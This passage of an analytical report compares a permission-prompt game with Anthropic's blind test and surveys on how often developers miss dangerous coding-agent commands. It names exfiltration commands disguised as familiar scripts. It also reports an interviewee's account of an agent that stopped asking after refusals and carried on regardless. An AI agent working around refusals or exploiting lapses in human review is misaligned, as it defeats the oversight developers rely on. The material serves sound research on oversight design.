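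Field rates also depend on what the researchers count. The 33% for Firefox covers warnings that fill the whole tab. When Akhawe and Felt included warnings inside smaller frames on a page, which people may not notice, the rate was 4.3%. Firefox also remembered which sites a user had accepted, whereas Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Standing permissions have the same effect on a coding agent's records. Once a developer permanently allows a harmless command, the log stops recording approvals for it, so their approval rate falls even though their judgement hasn't changed.

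Two other findings matter for a game often played by programmers in a hurry. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, bypassed 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. This suggests that people who know enough to do well in a test may also take more risks, though the pattern didn't hold for every type of warning. People can also be hastier when facing a familiar interruption than when playing a timed game. Of those who bypassed Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while players of *Continue? Y/N* averaged about six seconds per decision.

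### Study passwords and real ones

For *On the Ecological Validity of a Password Study* (2013), Fahl and colleagues asked 645 people at a German university to create passwords, some online and some in a laboratory, and compared these passwords with the same people's real university passwords. About 30% hadn't behaved in the study as they did in real life.

The study was therefore a reasonable guide to how most participants behave in real life. But a minority who don't take a study seriously can badly distort the estimate of a rare behaviour. Suppose 5% of people choose a terrible password in real life. If 30% of participants behave unrealistically, and a third of those make up a terrible password just to get through the study, the measured rate will be 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate.

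Real data can also mislead if they come from the wrong setting. *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, 2013) examined the main login passwords of more than 25,000 staff and students. These resembled passwords from research studies more consistently than they resembled leaked passwords from real but unimportant accounts. Similarly, approvals from a developer's throwaway weekend project might tell us less about how people supervise an agent on a company's live server than a good simulation would.

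### Applying this to permission prompts

Sea Hero Quest best predicted real-world navigation when the game and the real task required the same skill. *Continue? Y/N* exercises a skill that developers use at work, recognising a dangerous command. Someone who doesn't know that `curl` can send data to another server is likely to miss the danger both in the game and at work. But the game gives players little practice in judging whether a command suits the project, or in remembering what the agent changed 20 minutes earlier. It also can't show whether they would stop to read a prompt that interrupted their own work. Threats that almost every player catches probably reveal as little about individuals as the first level of Sea Hero Quest. The disguised `npm run` commands should distinguish careful players from careless ones better, if players have time to read the log.

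Players risk only points. If they respond like the role-playing bank customers, they will be less careful than developers, and the game's miss rate will be too high. Developers who run their agents in a container with backups, as some of the game's players did, also have little to lose from a bad command, so for them the difference may be small.

Having no goal except to judge commands probably has the opposite effect, because players can deny a command without holding up any work. A developer wants the agent to finish, just as someone browsing the web wants the page behind the warning. Adding a task to the game wouldn't necessarily make it realistic, though. The laboratory participants had a task, and their wish to complete it seems to have made them bypass more warnings than people did at home. To be realistic, the game's task would have to matter to players about as much as their own work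 does.

Nobody knows how large these effects are for permission prompts, so the game could overstate or understate how often developers miss threats. The game's miss rate of 34% equals odds of about 0.52 to 1. Suppose having something to lose halves those odds, and having no time limit halves them again. If being busy with other work then doubles the odds, developers would miss about 20% of threats. If it multiplies them by four, they would miss 34%, the same as the players, and if it multiplies them by eight, about 51%.

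The browser research also leaves open whether a game would overstate or understate how careful people are. Its laboratory participants were apparently less careful than real users. But when Sunshine and colleagues asked 409 people what they would do, fewer than half said they would continue past a certificate warning, and most participants in their laboratory study then did. A game in which approving a command has no real effect partly resembles both a laboratory study and a survey.

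### Testing the same developers twice

One study could check all three kinds of prediction. A team could ask 200 developers to play the game and to use a real coding agent for several weeks. During that time, the agent would show each developer ten fake threats, half disguised with familiar script names. Approving one would do nothing, as in Anthropic's August test. The developers would agree beforehand to research that might include simulated prompts, and would learn the details at the end. The team could also adopt Schechter and colleagues' rule that researchers may deceive participants only into believing they are less secure than they really are.

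Comparing each developer's results in the game and at work would show whether people who do better in the game also do better at work. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.60, much narrower than in the navigation studies. The team could also check whether the disguised commands were harder to catch at work, and by how much. The 2,000 decisions about fake threats would give the miss rate at work to within about four percentage points, even if decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.3. Because the game might make people more alert, half of the developers should play it only after their weeks with the agent.

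## The game compared with a blind test and with real use

Anthropic published a blind test of approval decisions in the same week that Wauters published the results of *Continue? Y/N*. The participants didn't know which of their actions the researchers were measuring, and they missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, compared with about 34% in the game.

### One dangerous prompt in a coding session

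Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers (13.6%) denied it. Allowing for chance, the true rate among similar people was probably between 11.5% and 15.7%. The automatic checker that was about to become the default blocked 89% of the same commands, although Anthropic had conceded in March that the checker was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action.

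Testers denied about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue can explain only part of the gap between the study and the game, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

The decline is better evidence of approval fatigue than anything in the game, but it isn't conclusive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Suppose careful testers answer 20 prompts in half an hour and deny 17% of threats, while hasty testers answer 60 and deny 5%. If the vendor had replaced a prompt after half an hour in every session, the denial rate would appear to fall from 17% at prompt 20 to 5% at prompt 60, even though nobody's attention had changed. Anthropic's article doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to replace the prompt. Picking a prompt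 number at random for each tester beforehand would have avoided most of this problem.

Even an alert tester might also have relaxed after 50 harmless prompts, having learned that threats were rare.

### Why the miss rates are so far apart

The game and the blind test differed in almost every respect that could affect the miss rate:

| | Game | Blind test |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | About 34% | 86.4% |
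| Prevalence | About 34% | One threat per session; under 2% of prompts in sessions with 50 or more before it |
| Warning | Players knew to look for threats | Testers knew they were under evaluation, but not for what |
| Clock | 60 seconds | No time limit mentioned |
| Goal | Earn points by judging commands | Do coding work |
| Stakes | Points and a short freeze | No project of the tester's own |
| Recruitment | Unpaid volunteers who followed a link | Paid testers hired through a vendor |

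The odds of approving a threat were about 12.5 times as high in the blind test as in the game, but the two differed in so many ways that nobody can attribute the gap to any one difference. Three differences that each multiplied the odds by 2.3 would produce a gap of about that size, as would one that multiplied them by 25 and another that halved them.

The commands were probably different too. Anthropic hasn't published its list, but it describes the commands as clearly dangerous, so harder commands are unlikely to explain the gap. Players of the game missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. They missed even `npm run analyze`, the hardest threat in the game, less often than the testers missed Anthropic's commands.

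On 10 August, Wauters added a note to scalex.dev saying the study "confirms" that asking the user about everything causes fatigue and doesn't catch threats effectively. Wauters also wrote that the miss rate fell over time, but presumably meant the catch rate.

The study supports the direction of Wauters's argument that if people who expect attacks miss a third of them, people who expect none should miss more. The testers did miss more. The game alone couldn't show whether its warnings and high prevalence of attacks helped players more than the time pressure and unfamiliar project hurt them. The comparison suggests that they did, at least compared with a paid coding session.

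Anthropic's study doesn't confirm the size of the game's miss rate. Its result would have fitted Wauters's argument whether players had missed 10% or 60% of threats. The study also doesn't test the ranking of commands, because Anthropic published no separate results for different kinds of threat, so the game is still the only evidence for Wauters's finding that familiar script names hide an attack.

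Anthropic could have explained some of the gap by telling half the testers to watch for dangerous commands and leaving everything else the same. With about 526 people in each half, comparing them would have measured the warning's effect to within about five percentage points.

### What the blind test leaves open

The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. In the online banking experiment, people who played a role entered the password after a full-page warning more often than people who used their own accounts. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

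Some testers may also have read the command and approved it anyway. Deleting every file matters much less on a machine that exists only for a study, and most of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they grant requests more readily in an isolated environment. The vendor recorded only approval or denial, so a tester who reasoned this way looks the same in the data as one who never read the prompt. The vendor could have separated the two groups with a question at the end of the session, such as whether the tester had noticed anything unusual.

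Because each person faced only one threat, the study can't show whether about one tester in seven catches nearly every threat and the rest catch none, or whether everyone catches about one threat in seven. In the first case, a company could improve safety by choosing its reviewers well. In the second, choosing different reviewers would hardly help, and the company would have to change the prompts or rely on them less.

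Anthropic doesn't report how often testers denied safe commands either. If testers denied 3% of safe commands, the same share that real users reject of all prompts, then after 50 prompts they were barely more likely to deny a dangerous command than a safe one.

The testers' experience is also unclear. The article calls them "professional testers", but the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison described on simonwillison.net, calls them "paid developers". A software tester may know less about command-line attacks than a developer.

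Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the study in an article explaining why it was replacing manual approval with its own automatic checker. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the 86.4% miss rate could be far off without changing the conclusion. But outsiders can't check the study properly without the commands, the instructions to testers, the number of prompts in each session and the timing of the swap.

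The study has received little outside scrutiny, and no outside team appears to have repeated the human part. The day after publication, Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted that constant approval requests don't lead to safe behaviour. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but not of the human result.

### What approval rates can and can't show

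Anthropic's figures put the share of prompts that Claude Code's users approve at 93% in March and 97% in August. If both figures measure the same thing, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved and proposed fewer commands worth rejecting.

An approval rate differs from a miss rate because most requests are harmless. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each answer 1,000 prompts, ten of which are threats, and each deny 30. The careful developer denies all ten threats and 20 commands that were merely unwanted. The careless one denies 30 harmless commands and approves all ten threats. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the careful developer has a miss rate of 0% and the careless one has a miss rate of 100%.

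The approval rate sets a lower limit on the miss rate if threats are common enough. If 50 of the 1,000 prompts were threats, 30 denials could stop at most 30 of them, so the developer would miss at least 20 of the 50, or 40%. If fewer than 3% of the prompts were threats, the 30 denials could have stopped all of them.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, about 13 times the rate for permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent would build. A user can reject it just because they prefer another approach.

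Developers seem to care more about the agent's direction than about individual commands. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. This difference could lead people to reject many plans and few prompts even if they read both.

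Approval records also leave out every command that runs without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. If half of all threats ran without a prompt and people missed half of the rest, 75% would get through, even though people would have missed only 50% of the threats they were prompted about.

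Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. The scale ran from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is stronger evidence than a game can provide that human approval lets serious mistakes through. But it isn't the rate at which users miss harmful actions, because flagged sessions aren't typical and the figure doesn't show how many harmful actions users stopped.

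Users can also supervise an agent without reading each prompt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. Experienced users were more likely to approve actions automatically, but they also interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. Interrupting can stop an agent that has drifted from its task over several minutes, but it is much less useful against a command that sends access keys to a stranger in under a second.

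### What developers say about their own care

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and asked how closely they review the code an agent writes and how closely they check what its actions will do before approving them. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

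The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, but the survey was too small to show that they behave alike. Careful code reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 19 percentage points less likely to seven points more likely to approve actions this way. Developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, less often approved four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

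Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Other differences between the groups could explain it, so it doesn't show that awareness causes carelessness. Still, it gives less reason to expect that a game will change how developers work merely by alerting them to the danger.

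The survey and game results differ on which threats get the least attention. Developers said they were least likely to skip close review when approving requests to read secrets and other sensitive files, and 21% said they often did. In the game, the category that includes such commands had the highest miss rate. Both results could be right, because a developer may intend to check every request for secrets but not recognise that `cat ~/.kube/config` is one.

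These are reports of habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. Wu and colleagues therefore don't count such approvals as mistakes. They also didn't ask about standing permissions, so two developers who gave the same answer may have been thinking of very different sets of prompts.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. If everyone who claimed to read carefully always caught clearly dangerous commands, a similar group would catch at least 47.7% of them. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6%. Many testers may have been less careful than the practitioners, but the practitioners may also overestimate how careful they are. Their answers also depended on the wording, since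 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions.

In *Continue? Y/N*, denying a threat stops it, but in real work an agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. While debugging, one interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent that was supposed to ask before acting. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. Even someone who answers every prompt correctly may therefore not prevent the harm.

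Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue or a deadline. A system that learned from them could stop requesting approval for the very commands its user no longer reads.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Yan's simulated day measured what its 113 participants did, though they weren't developers. They supervised an assistant that handled email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its assigned tasks. For example, it read the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

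The 34 people who had to answer a prompt for every action approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones. They also approved 94.1% of the necessary actions, so they weren't refusing indiscriminately. Their approval of overreach ranged from 20.6% for a public post saying the user was travelling to 88.2% for a phone call to confirm the flight. Many people would consider that call helpful, and without it the overall rate falls to 32.4%. That is close to the game's miss rate, but this is probably a coincidence, because buying $12 of travel insurance without being asked is a very different mistake from sending a company's data to an attacker.

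Reducing the number of prompts didn't clearly help. For 44 other participants, an AI model approved eight harmless actions in advance and left the other ten for them to review, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions.

The remaining 35 participants, who set rules in advance, let through about 60% of the overreach. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made a request. Participants personally approved nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

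Some of these approvals contradicted what people had said earlier. Before the simulation, participants had judged examples of what the assistant might do. The group with rules later received prompts for 56 overreaching actions that they had said the assistant should never take, and approved 24 of them. Seeing an action in context may have changed some minds for good reasons. Still, what people say in a survey that they would refuse doesn't reliably predict what they do refuse. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who let the most overreach through.

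Yan's results are also limited because the participants had no real money or messages at stake, and because Yan recruited some of the people in the group with rules after the random assignment had ended. Leaving out those late recruits didn't change the main finding.

In both the game and Yan's simulation, participants had only to judge requests. Players of the game let through about 34% of what they should have stopped, and Yan's three groups let through about 40% to 60%. In Anthropic's study, where the prompts interrupted other work, people let through 86.4%. This fits the idea that a second task makes people less careful, but the three studies also used different people, requests and proportions of threats. Testing the idea would take an experiment in which half the players of a permission game also had code to finish.

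### Planted prompts at work

Testing the same developers in the game and at work would show how well performance in one predicts performance in the other, but it would require planting fake threats among their real prompts.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an agent wears down the skills that oversight requires. One of their remedies is a similar check, done routinely, in which a company plants known errors, called "canaries", in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training.

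Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. A measure can also become less informative once people aim for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A developer whose bonus depended on catching planted prompts could catch them all by denying everything unfamiliar. A study should therefore withhold individual results from employers and count how many harmless commands each developer denies.

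Agreeing in advance to receive simulated prompts might make developers more alert. With permission, the researchers could measure this by comparing how often each developer denied ordinary prompts before and after joining. If the rate jumped from 3% to 10% and then gradually returned to 3% over two weeks, the later weeks would be a better guide to normal behaviour.

The planted prompts would also have to be rare. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day would see about 1,000 in 20 working days, so ten fake threats would make up 1% of the total.

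Making planted commands convincing would be harder than it was in Anthropic's study, where the vendor only had to change the text on the screen. Changing the text is enough for `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, where the danger is in the command itself, but a careful developer shown `npm run analyze` would open `package.json` and find a harmless script. The researchers would have to show a fake version of that file too, or the most careful people would approve the command for good reasons and count as having missed the danger.

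The researchers would also need a plan for developers who catch a fake threat. Someone who believes their agent has tried to steal access keys may shut it down, change every password and alert colleagues. The researchers should therefore tell developers that the prompt was a test immediately after they deny it. They could wait until the end to tell developers who approve a fake threat, since telling them at once would put them on guard for the next one. Developers who catch threats would then get more feedback than those who miss them, so the researchers should analyse each person's first planted prompt separately.

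Suitable participants may become harder to find. Automatic checks are now the default on several Claude Code plans, so the people who still answer every prompt are increasingly those who chose to. They may be more careful than the users who approved 97% of prompts before the change. Researchers could ask a random group of volunteers to switch back to manual approval for the study, but those volunteers would need time to get used to the prompts again.

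Adding a third setting would help explain any difference between the game and work. Each developer could play the game, do a blind coding session on a throwaway project, and receive planted prompts in their own work, in an order that varies between developers. If the researchers used the same kinds of threat throughout and made them equally rare in the two coding settings, comparing the throwaway project with the developer's own work would show how much having something to lose affects the results. Comparing the throwaway project with the game would show the combined effect of the warning, the clock, the scoring and the high share of threats.
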